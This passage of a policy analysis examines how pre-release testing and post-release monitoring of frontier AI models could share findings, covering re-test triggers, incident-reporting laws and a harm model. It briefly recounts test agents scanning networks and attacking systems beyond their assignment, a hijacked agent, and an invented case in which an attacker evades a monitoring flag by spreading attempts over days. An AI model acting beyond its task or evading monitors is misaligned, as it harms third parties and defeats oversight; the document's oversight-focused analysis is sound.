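GAO's four tests were too few to measure detection rates, but a larger version is feasible. Investigators could run both scenarios ten times on each of the four platforms. At 12 hours a test, the 80 tests would take at most 960 hours, or 24 working weeks for one person, plus the time to verify the answers. If all ten attempts at one scenario succeeded on one platform, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 69%, compared with 2.5% after a single successful attempt. Using the same scenarios on every platform would also allow comparisons between platforms.

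Different people would have to make the attempts, because an investigator who has succeeded once will find the second attempt easier. GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, so the group should include beginners as well as specialists. Adding a second group with access only to search engines would address Anthropic's objection about uplift. Repeating the tests after each major release would show whether the improvements all four companies reported had made the work harder for someone free to change tactics.

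Even then, the results would show what determined people could get from the products, but only the developers' records and police investigations can provide evidence of how many people were trying.

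## How findings pass between testers and monitors

To protect people after release, test results must reach the staff who run the model's filters and the companies that build products on it. Evaluators also need evidence of misuse in a form they can use to improve the next test. Rao and colleagues expect monitoring findings to feed back into system design and pre-deployment testing, and Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, call for the same in medical AI. They describe writing this feedback loop into formal rules as "the next frontier in algorithmic governance", which suggests that few organisations have done it. Ziosi and colleagues set out to list the open problems in managing frontier AI risk, but left monitoring and reporting for later to keep their review manageable.

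### From test to use

A finding about capability should determine which safeguards a model needs. Most large developers' frameworks already connect capability thresholds to safeguards, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Outsiders can't tell how much a CAISI finding affects these decisions, because CAISI's agreements with developers are unpublished.

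The finding should also determine what the developer logs and flags. Suppose a model can take over a company's network, always by trying stolen passwords on one machine after another. A monitor that looks for this sequence will raise fewer false alarms than one that looks for any talk of hacking. Evaluators can describe such signs well because they have read the records of every attempt. NIST's announcement of the agreements doesn't mention such advice, so it is unclear how often, if ever, CAISI gives it.

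For cyber risks, the White House order already links a finding to early access. Once the NSA has designated a model as covered, the developer and the government can choose which trusted partners get early access to it.

Deployers probably learn the least. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A bank could learn from such a report that a model is good at hacking, but the law doesn't require the developer to say which of the model's actions the bank should log.

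A short hand-over record could fill this gap. The table shows what it would need to contain, with an invented example.

| Entry | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Checkpoint 3, received March 1 | People apply the result to a later checkpoint |
| Conditions | Cyber filters off, command line, no memory between sessions, 50 million tokens per attempt | Nobody notices that the product has better tools than the test did |
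| Capability found | Took over a practice company network; failed on an industrial one after losing track of passwords | Engineers know the score but not which step to block |
| Uncertainty | 2 successes in 10 attempts (95% interval 3% to 56%); 0 in 10 (upper bound 26%) | Readers treat the zero as proof that the model can't do it |
| Signs to watch for | One account trying the same passwords on several machines | Monitors search too broadly and reviewers drown in false alarms |
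| When it lapses | October 1, or earlier if the model changes or anyone adds memory | People rely on the result after the reason for it has gone |

Knowing why a model failed a test is as useful as knowing its score, because the reason shows which changes would make the result obsolete. In this example the model failed for lack of memory, so adding a memory feature should immediately invalidate the reassuring result, while giving the assistant a new voice shouldn't affect it.

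The complete record would also help an attacker by showing what the model does well and what the monitors look for. The developer's safeguard team needs the whole record. Most deployers need only the conditions, the signs and the lapse date, which the developer could send them under its ordinary confidentiality terms.

### From use to test

When a model has helped with a real attack, evaluators can rebuild the attack as a test. They need to know what the attacker asked for, which tools the model had and where it succeeded or got stuck. They replace the real targets with invented ones and write several variations, so that a developer can't pass by blocking one prompt. Keeping some variations private also makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

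One attempt to reproduce an incident isn't enough, because an AI agent can behave differently when given the same task twice. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 60 runs without the fault to conclude that it occurs in less than about 5% of runs.

Near misses should be treated the same way. OpenAI's staff noticed agents scanning the company's research network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI had suffered damage by then, but an evaluator could already have built a test of whether the agents would attack systems beyond their assignment.

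Evidence from use can also correct the threat scenarios behind a test and add ones that nobody thought of. A scenario in which one user openly asks for help with a crime would not have covered the GTG-1002 attackers, who disguised and divided their work. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

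New patterns of use can show testers what to examine even when nobody has complained. Dai and colleagues cite a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the change almost as it happened. The posts can't show how common such use was, but they would have been a good reason to test how the model responds to distressed users. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues add that people change how they write prompts as they get used to a model, so a test set that resembled real use at launch gradually stops resembling it.

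Evaluators shouldn't base a test entirely on past incidents, however, because counts of known incidents partly reflect what monitors can catch. Tests built only from detected attacks would leave out the attacks that monitoring misses, which are the ones that most need testing. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone drawing conclusions from operational data first state what the data measure, under which conditions, and how many opportunities there were for the event to occur.

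Very little is public about how much of this material reaches government evaluators. NIST hasn't explained whether CAISI's agreements require developers to report incidents or whether developers do so voluntarily.

### When a released model should go back for testing

A re-test trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a released model to be evaluated again. Without one, somebody has to argue for each new test, usually against a product team that has a launch date to meet. The triggers below are proposals, and each calls for the smallest test that would answer the question it raises.

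| Trigger | Reason for it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint or further training | Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint finished a practice network that the earlier one couldn't | Capability and safeguard tests |
| New tool, longer memory or much larger token budget | It may remove the reason the model failed | Tasks the model failed for that reason |
| Changed filters or account controls | Earlier safeguard results no longer describe the product | Safeguard tests only |
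| A jailbreak that works on many requests | Other people can copy it within hours | Safeguard tests with variations of the jailbreak |
| Serious incident or near miss | It shows that a route to harm exists in practice | A reconstruction of the event |
| New pattern of use | The original threat scenarios may not cover it | The scenarios first, then any missing tests |
| Unusual rise in user reports | It may reveal a fault that no single report would | Tests of the suspected fault |
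| A fixed expiry date | It catches changes that nobody reported | A short selection of the most important tasks |

California requires a large developer's framework to describe what triggers an update to the framework and how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. Each developer sets its own criteria, and a modification that meets them requires a new report but not an outside test. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require the NSA to review a substantially modified model again. Neither approach would clearly cover a new jailbreak, which can make the result of a safeguard test obsolete without any change to the model.

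The trigger based on user reports needs the most care. In the vaccine reporting system that Dai and colleagues take as a model, officials investigate when people report a problem more often than usual. Suppose an AI developer normally gets four reports a week of a certain fault and re-tests the model if it gets ten or more. If reports arrive independently, chance alone would produce ten or more in about 0.8% of weeks, or slightly less often than once every two years. If the number of users then doubled and the fault stayed equally common, the developer would expect eight reports a week and would re-test needlessly in about 28% of weeks. The trigger should therefore count reports per user or per conversation.

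Too many triggers for re-testing would make the system unworkable. If a developer changed its product every week and each change led to two weeks of full testing, that developer alone would require 104 weeks of testing a year. Companies would then have a strong incentive to describe every change as minor. If the re-tests were narrow, the developer could run most of them and send CAISI the results, and CAISI could repeat a few as a check. That would save CAISI's small staff much work, but it relies on developers to report their own bad results.

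### A cyber case from start to finish

This invented case uses the hand-over record above. A developer releases the model on April 6, 2027, and a software company builds it into a maintenance assistant for water utilities.

| Date in 2027 | Person responsible | What happens | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | CAISI's lead evaluator | Sends the record to the developer | Part of the result is secret and the filter engineers have no clearance |
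| March 19 | Developer's head of safeguards | Flags accounts that try the same passwords on several machines in one day, and tells deployers about the sign | Deployers get only the public transparency report |
| July 8 | Software company's engineering manager | Adds memory between sessions | The manager doesn't know that this cancels the test result |
| August 3 | Utility's security manager | Blocks the assistant as it tries old passwords on a pump-control computer, and alerts the software company | The utility treats it as an ordinary login error |
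| August 9 | Developer's lead investigator | Finds that an intruder used an employee's account for five days | The software company's contract with the utility forbids sharing the logs |
| August 12 | Developer's head of safeguards | Sends CAISI the sequence of steps, without names or conversations | The developer's lawyers object, and no law requires the report |
| August 26 | CAISI's lead evaluator | Repeats the industrial test with memory switched on | Evaluators are busy with unreleased models |
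| September 2 | Developer's head of safeguards | Extends the flag from one day to 30 and warns every deployer that uses memory | The developer repairs only this customer's product |

The exchange breaks down once, on July 8. The manager tells nobody about the new memory, so no one runs a re-test. The intruder then works in short sessions, trying passwords on only one machine each day. The assistant remembers which passwords it has already tried, and the daily flag never goes off.

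In March the model had failed on the industrial network in all ten attempts. In August, with memory, it succeeds in five of ten. If memory made no difference and five of the 20 attempts were going to succeed anyway, the chance that all five would fall in the August group is

C(10,5) / C(20,5) = 252 / 15,504 ≈ 1.6%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Memory is therefore the likely explanation, provided that CAISI changed nothing else about the test. CAISI sends out a new record with the August result and adds the task to its set for the next model.

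The repair takes 30 days from the utility's alert. If the manager had reported the memory feature on July 8, a re-test as long as the one in August would have finished by July 22, 12 days before the utility blocked the assistant.

The exchange is most likely to stall on August 12. Until then, everyone who acts has a direct reason to, since the utility wants to protect its pumps and the developer wants to find the intruder. Once the developer has banned the account, it gains little from telling CAISI, even though doing so would greatly benefit other companies' customers. The state reporting laws also don't cover the case, because nobody has died or been hurt.

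### What developers must report

California's SB 53 is already in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, Senate bill *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice adds deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

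| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
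| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of these events:

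- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

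Only the last of these can happen without harm, so the laws probably miss much of the evidence that testers need. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign broke into several organisations, but nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A cyberattack also counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and the people behind GTG-1002 approved its steps. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could count only as deception of the developer. OpenAI could argue that agents in a hacking test had done roughly what the test was for, but a regulator could reply that the test wasn't designed to make them escape.

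When the deadline starts also matters. Anthropic discovered in July that its models had broken into real organisations months earlier. If the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that doesn't check its records never has to report. New York's rule has the same weakness, although a developer there can't wait for certainty once it has good reason to believe an incident occurred.

The European rules cover more kinds of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious harm to health, property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights, for which the code sets a separate deadline. The two-day deadline applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the disruption as "serious and irreversible", which is a high bar. A developer might need more than two days to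 learn whether a power company can restore its systems.

It is also unclear which less obvious cases count as serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code leaves the criteria open. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on incident reporting that September, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, whose reporting duty is separate from the one for frontier models.

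### Do the reports reach CAISI?

None of these laws requires anyone to send a report to CAISI. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general "may" pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, through which companies and the public submit reports, doesn't mention CAISI or any other federal recipient.

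California's law requires the office to restrict summaries of risk from internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and doesn't expressly allow the office to forward them. New York can send both incident reports and these summaries to other government bodies. Since several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, New York's rule could be more useful to CAISI, if New York decides to share the documents. In Europe, reports go to the AI Office, and there appears to be no public arrangement for passing them to the US government.

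A forwarded report might not help CAISI much anyway, because California and New York require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An evaluator couldn't reproduce the invented water case without the model version, tools, settings and sequence of steps, which are in the hand-over record but can be left out of the report. California will start producing annual summaries in 2027 and New York in 2028, but these will combine incidents and omit companies' names, so they can show broad patterns at most.

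Information can also reach CAISI directly in two ways. A developer can send CAISI the same report that it sends to California, and its agreement with CAISI may already require this. CalMatters (2025) also highlighted the law's protection for whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can take certain serious concerns to "a federal authority", which on a plain reading includes CAISI. Their disclosures could reveal a danger a company was hiding, but they can't replace routine reports.

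The state laws allow a better arrangement. California and New York can each accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident-reporting rules, if it is at least as strict. If NIST published suitable guidance and both states accepted it, developers could satisfy both states by reporting to CAISI. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California wouldn't have to. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal guidance would be breaking state law, which would give the voluntary guidance some legal force. But CAISI, which already has few resources, would become the main recipient of urgent reports.

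### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created another channel. It gave the Treasury until July 2, 2026, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The order doesn't give NIST or CAISI a role in the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws in software, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the repairs. Suppose three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use. Without coordination, the program's maker might get three confusing reports and have to check each one. The clearinghouse could check the flaw once, combine the reports and make sure hospitals receive the patch.

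This would be a useful way to turn a model's hacking ability into better defences, but the order refers only to software vulnerabilities. It would cover a flaw in hospital software, but may not cover a jailbreak, a new method of fraud or an agent that ignores its instructions. The attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would have been a borderline case, because it combined ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent. CAISI would need a separate way to tell other developers about the hijacking.

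A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies and criminals. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by deleting the details of each flaw after it is repaired and keeping the most serious flaws in separate systems, though this would slow its work somewhat.

### Why people hold information back

Secrecy can keep a finding, such as a result from the NSA's classified benchmark, from leaving the government. The agencies could give security clearances to a few employees at each developer, but those employees couldn't explain to their colleagues why a filter had to change. A small water utility will probably never have anyone with a clearance. An unclassified summary would reach more people, but it might leave out the one step that an engineer needs to block.

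Federal secrecy can also limit what a state learns. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreements count as contracts and forbid developers from disclosing certain findings, a developer might have to keep those findings from California. Publishing the agreements' confidentiality terms, without any test results, would settle this.

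Protecting trade secrets makes it harder to warn competitors about a flaw they may share. If CAISI finds a jailbreak that works on one developer's model, it may well work on others. CAISI could warn everyone without naming the company, but only five developers are known to have agreements, so the others could often guess the source. It could wait until the first developer has fixed the problem, but that would leave the others' customers exposed in the meantime. A short fixed delay, perhaps two weeks, would be a reasonable compromise for most flaws, though not for one that criminals are already using.

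Privacy is a better reason for developers to withhold conversations than to withhold everything. They can send evaluators a reconstructed task instead of a customer's words, as in the water case. The reconstruction loses some detail, and occasionally an attack worked because of its exact wording. A report may also identify a user even if it leaves out names.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, useful information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident, so the European Commission wants providers to track and document it beforehand. This conflicts with promises to store as little data as possible. A developer could keep only the technical record of an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran, and delete the conversation, but commands can contain personal data too.

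Fear of being sued or prosecuted may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but doesn't stop a court from using them as evidence. New York's law doesn't give private individuals a right to sue over violations, and it lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. The White House order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is clearly aimed at criminals, but a company whose test agents have broken into someone else's network would still want legal advice before reporting it to a federal agency.

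The penalties for failing to report are small compared with what a lawsuit or a suspended product could cost. In California, the fine is at most $1 million and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is always less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

Developers have a specific reason to worry about CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that gives CAISI proof of a dangerous capability is giving it to a department that can restrict the product. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses what it learns from access to covered models, and the unpublished framework may contain them. Those limits might not cover an incident report about a model already on sale.

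One remedy would be a legal promise that the government won't use voluntarily shared information to punish the company that supplied it. If the promise is too broad, a company could protect itself by reporting its own misconduct before anyone else discovered it. The promise also shouldn't prevent the government from acting on a warning of an imminent attack. Congress could bar fines based on a prompt and honest report while still allowing emergency action. It could also withdraw the protection from companies that hide or falsify evidence. Developers would still fear emergency action, which hurt Anthropic most.

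Another remedy is to send reports to a body with no power to punish. Rao and colleagues cite research that identifies the lack of a central reporting body as a gap. American aviation has had one for decades: pilots can report their mistakes to a programme run by NASA rather than by the regulator that issues their licences. Dai and colleagues name this programme as one of their inspirations. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. That is easy with many thousands of pilots but much harder with a handful of frontier developers, since a description of a model's abilities may be enough to identify its maker. The approach would probably work better for deployers, because there are many more of them and a bank or a water company could report a near miss without revealing which one it was.

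## How to divide the work by type of risk

CAISI has $10 million a year, and good tests are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a tester who wants to find out whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, CAISI's entire budget would cover 100 to 200 flaws.

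Four questions help decide where to spend more money or time: how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon it shows, and whether anyone between the developer and the victim can see it. Monitoring works best against harm that shows early and someone can stop or repair. If the damage is permanent by the time anyone notices it, only earlier work could have helped.

### A simple model of remaining harm

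Everyone recommends several layers of protection, but "nobody says what a layer is worth", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains. A rough calculation is possible. Call an attempt to cause serious harm with a model a dangerous case if it would succeed without any protection. Testing catches a case if it leads to a safeguard that stops it, so a weakness that evaluators find but nobody fixes counts as missed. Then:

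expected remaining harm = dangerous cases × share missed before release × share of those missed again in use × harm per case + harm done before monitoring reacts

In a hypothetical example, a model leads to 100 dangerous cases a year, each of which would do $1 million of damage if not caught. Testing catches 80. Monitoring catches 80% of the other 20, or 16 cases, but only after each has done $100,000 of damage. Those 16 cases do $1.6 million of damage and the four that both stages miss do $4 million, for a total of $5.6 million.

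To see what monitoring contributes, let N be the number of cases, a the share missed before release and b the share of those missed in use. H is the full harm per case, and h is the harm a case does before monitoring stops it. Without monitoring, the harm would be N × a × H. Monitoring prevents

N × a × (1 − b) × (H − h)

which is $14.4 million in the example. If monitoring reacts so late that h is almost as large as H, even a monitor that never misses a case prevents almost nothing.

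### When both stages miss the same things

The $5.6 million estimate depends on the two stages making independent errors. In that case, two stages that each catch 80% of cases together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if monitoring catches only 30% of what testing missed, together they miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and the remaining harm rises to $14.6 million.

A monitor's overall catch rate wouldn't reveal this problem. Out of 100 staged attacks, a monitor could catch 74 of the 80 that testing had already dealt with but only six of the other 20, and its overall rate would be 80%. Developers should report separately how well their monitors detect attacks that get past the safeguards. GAO's covert tests produced some attacks of this kind.

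Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the chance that ten safety techniques all fail at once if each fails 10% of the time. The chance is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave well and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. They didn't examine safety evaluations, but consider them a promising extra layer because evaluations work so differently from these techniques.

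*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) directly measured how often programs written to the same specification fail together, repeating a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. The study ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped a good deal, since taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

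Testers and monitors also work from much the same list of threats, which includes only those somebody has thought of. If neither team imagines attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 group did, both will probably miss them. Using AI models as graders can create another shared weakness. Developers rely heavily on their own models to score behaviour during training, and these graders can be fooled or systematically biased, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

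One remedy is to give monitors information that testers lack, such as patterns of use over several weeks or reports from victims. Suppose a monitor catches only half of all cases, but its mistakes are unrelated to the testers'. Together they miss 10% of cases, fewer than the 14% missed by the testers and the monitor with the 80% catch rate. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions.

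### Cyber, biology and chemistry

The answers to the four questions differ between the three fields that CAISI tests.

| Question | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad could it be? | Usually limited, occasionally national | Possibly worldwide, because disease spreads | Probably local |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, with patches and backups, but stolen data stays stolen | Possibly not | Not for the injured, but the chemical can't multiply |
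| How soon does it show? | Within minutes or months | Weeks to years after the first question to a model | Probably soon after an attack |
| Who could see it? | Developers, victims and security firms | Developers see the questions but not the laboratory | Developers, and perhaps chemical suppliers |

The next table applies the model to cyber and biology, again with invented numbers. A government has a fixed sum to spend on either testing or monitoring. In cyber, spending it on testing would lower the share missed before release from 30% to 27%. Spending it on monitoring would lower the share missed in use from 40% to 30%, the larger drop, because monitors have many real attacks to learn from. In biology, testing would lower the share missed before release from 30% to 20%, and monitoring would lower the share missed in use from 80% to 75%. Laboratory work takes time, so the example assumes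 that monitors who catch a biological case do so before it causes harm.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases a year | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Share missed before release | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those missed in use | 40% | 80% |
| Harm per case missed by both stages | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Harm per case before monitoring reacts | $200,000 | None |
| Expected remaining harm a year | $156 million | $2.4 billion |
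| The same, with better testing | $140 million | $1.6 billion |
| The same, with better monitoring | $132 million | $2.25 billion |

With these numbers, the money should go to monitoring for cyber risks and to testing for biological risks. Halving the damage done before cyber monitors react would save $18 million, more than better cyber testing would save.

Spending on biology seems more worthwhile than spending on cyber, but that depends on a guess that one dangerous biological case occurs each decade. If one occurred every thousand years, better biological testing would save only $8 million a year, less than the $24 million saved by better cyber monitoring. Nobody has the data to choose between those guesses. A government might still put biology first, because a country can absorb many small losses more easily than a single loss of $100 billion.

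The judgement about cyber has the most evidence behind it. Attempts are frequent and leave traces, as the GTG-1002 case and Hugging Face's detection of its intruders showed. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so quick repairs are possible. But damage can spread just as fast, as it did with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. The weakest assumption is that hospitals and water companies will install patches promptly. If they don't, faster detection by the developer prevents much less harm, and part of the money would be better spent on helping them with repairs.

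For biology, the argument for acting early is that a biological weapon made with AI could do irreversible or global harm before anyone had learned much. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with older high-risk industries, which became safer by learning from accidents. It is much less certain how often a model would determine whether an attempt to make such a weapon succeeded. The 2026 laboratory trial provides only partial evidence on this, since it tested novices with 2025 models.

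Rare events also make it almost impossible to measure whether testing and monitoring fail in the same cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make a similar argument about backup software: when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Developers should therefore be cautious about relying on later review to compensate for weak biological safeguards. Most additional spending should go to testing those safeguards before release and to filters that block dangerous answers immediately. Reviewing conversations afterwards still has some value, because a reviewer who spots a plan early may have weeks to stop it.

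There is very little evidence on chemical risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes an account of an AI system that, before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, designed the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier than any known chemical weapon. Designing a molecule on a computer is far from making and spreading it, so the example is weak evidence of how much a chatbot would help someone poison people.

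Chemistry probably belongs between the other two fields, since a chemical doesn't reproduce, victims may fall ill quickly and a supplier might notice a strange order. These are mostly assumptions, so funding should probably go first to measuring the risk. For example, a trial could have people with little training make harmless substances that require similar skills, some with a model and some without. Until then, any precise split between testing and monitoring would be a guess.

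### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the second stage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the safeguards developers apply to a model in use are then largely absent, which makes evaluation before release especially important. In the first invented example, the remaining harm would rise from $5.6 million to as much as $20 million. To bring it back to $5.6 million, testing and the safeguards that follow from it would have to stop 94.4% of dangerous cases instead of 80%.

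Testing a model before its weights are published is demanding, because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals. Evaluators should test what the model can do without those refusals and with further training for a dangerous task. They also need to leave a safety margin for future tools, since people will still have their copies when those tools arrive. A developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, and publish the weights only if use and further testing revealed nothing serious.

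How often people misuse downloaded models is mostly unknown, so the size of the increase is a guess. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one more may add little danger, and holding it back would mainly inconvenience legitimate users. The case for waiting is much stronger for a model well ahead of anything available, particularly if its new abilities are in biology.

### What carries over from medicines

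Medicine already combines trials before approval with surveillance afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in *Step 5*, a guide for patients, that it is impossible to have complete safety information about a medicine when it is approved. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that appeared in none of 1,000 patients could still affect up to 0.3% of users, or 3,000 in every million.

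Some drug safety problems appear after approval. Healio (2017) describes a study by Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them received a new safety warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so in most cases the FDA warned doctors and patients about the risk and left the drug on the market.

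Surveillance of medicines also misses many adverse reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of 674 Canadian cases reached the national monitoring programme. AI companies that wait for complaints will probably miss most problems too.

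Some of the FDA's methods would work for AI. A drug maker generally needs approval before it changes a drug's formulation, labelling or strength, which works like a legally binding re-test trigger. Through its Sentinel Initiative, the FDA set out to search large health databases for safety problems instead of relying only on reports. The FDA says it also publishes a safety review once a new drug has been on sale for 18 months or 10,000 patients have used it, whichever comes later. A fixed review point would suit AI too, but it would need different thresholds, because a popular chatbot could reach 10,000 users on its first day and might be obsolete before 18 months had passed.

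The comparison also fails in more basic ways. Evidence about a drug accumulates because its active ingredient normally stays the same, whereas an AI product may change every month, and each change can make some of the earlier evidence obsolete. Some users also search for jailbreaks and post them online for others to copy, while patients don't search for the most harmful way to take a drug and share it. A trial can therefore estimate how often a side effect occurs, but a safeguard test can't estimate how often misuse will occur in the same way. Harm is also easier to trace to a drug, since a patient who falls ill usually knows which medicine they took, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

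A strong regulator doesn't guarantee good monitoring either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan. The paper covers systems that make predictions, such as diagnostic tools, and describes monitoring as an unsolved problem even for these.

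Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets patients use a promising drug before the usual evidence of benefit is complete. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved this way between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That figure isn't comparable with the 32% in the Downing study, because it includes milder warnings. But the Downing study itself found higher rates of safety events among drugs with accelerated approval and among those approved close to a regulatory deadline (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). These associations don't prove that haste caused the problems, but they are a reason to be wary of a 30-day limit on testing AI models, especially if a developer can release a model when the reviewers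 run out of time.

### Where to put the weight

Representative Gottheimer wants to rely mainly on review before release. On November 17 he called it "very important" to examine powerful models before deployment, according to MeriTalk, and his American AI Security Act would make an NSA review compulsory. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also gives federal testing a role in the framework she released in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic favours a much narrower power to block releases. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by a leading lab has yet caused damage on the scale set out in Anthropic's draft bill.

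Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, has raised probably the most serious objection to these plans, telling Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic support his point, since they happened during tests inside the companies. Supporters of compulsory review could respond by proposing one assessment before a model gets tools or internet access inside the company and another before its release.

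Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, would go further by slowing AI development while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Slowing development would address Hobbhahn's objection better than any review at launch, but Wiblin doesn't think Congress currently has the votes to override a presidential veto of rules that strong.

Others put more weight on what happens after release. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous auditing because many of the most consequential behaviours appear only once a system is in use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, wants the government to track AI capabilities better, change policy quickly and respond better to incidents. It also wants to strengthen CAISI and have officials prepare a plan for compulsory tests in case voluntary ones prove inadequate, so its disagreement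 with Gottheimer is largely about timing.

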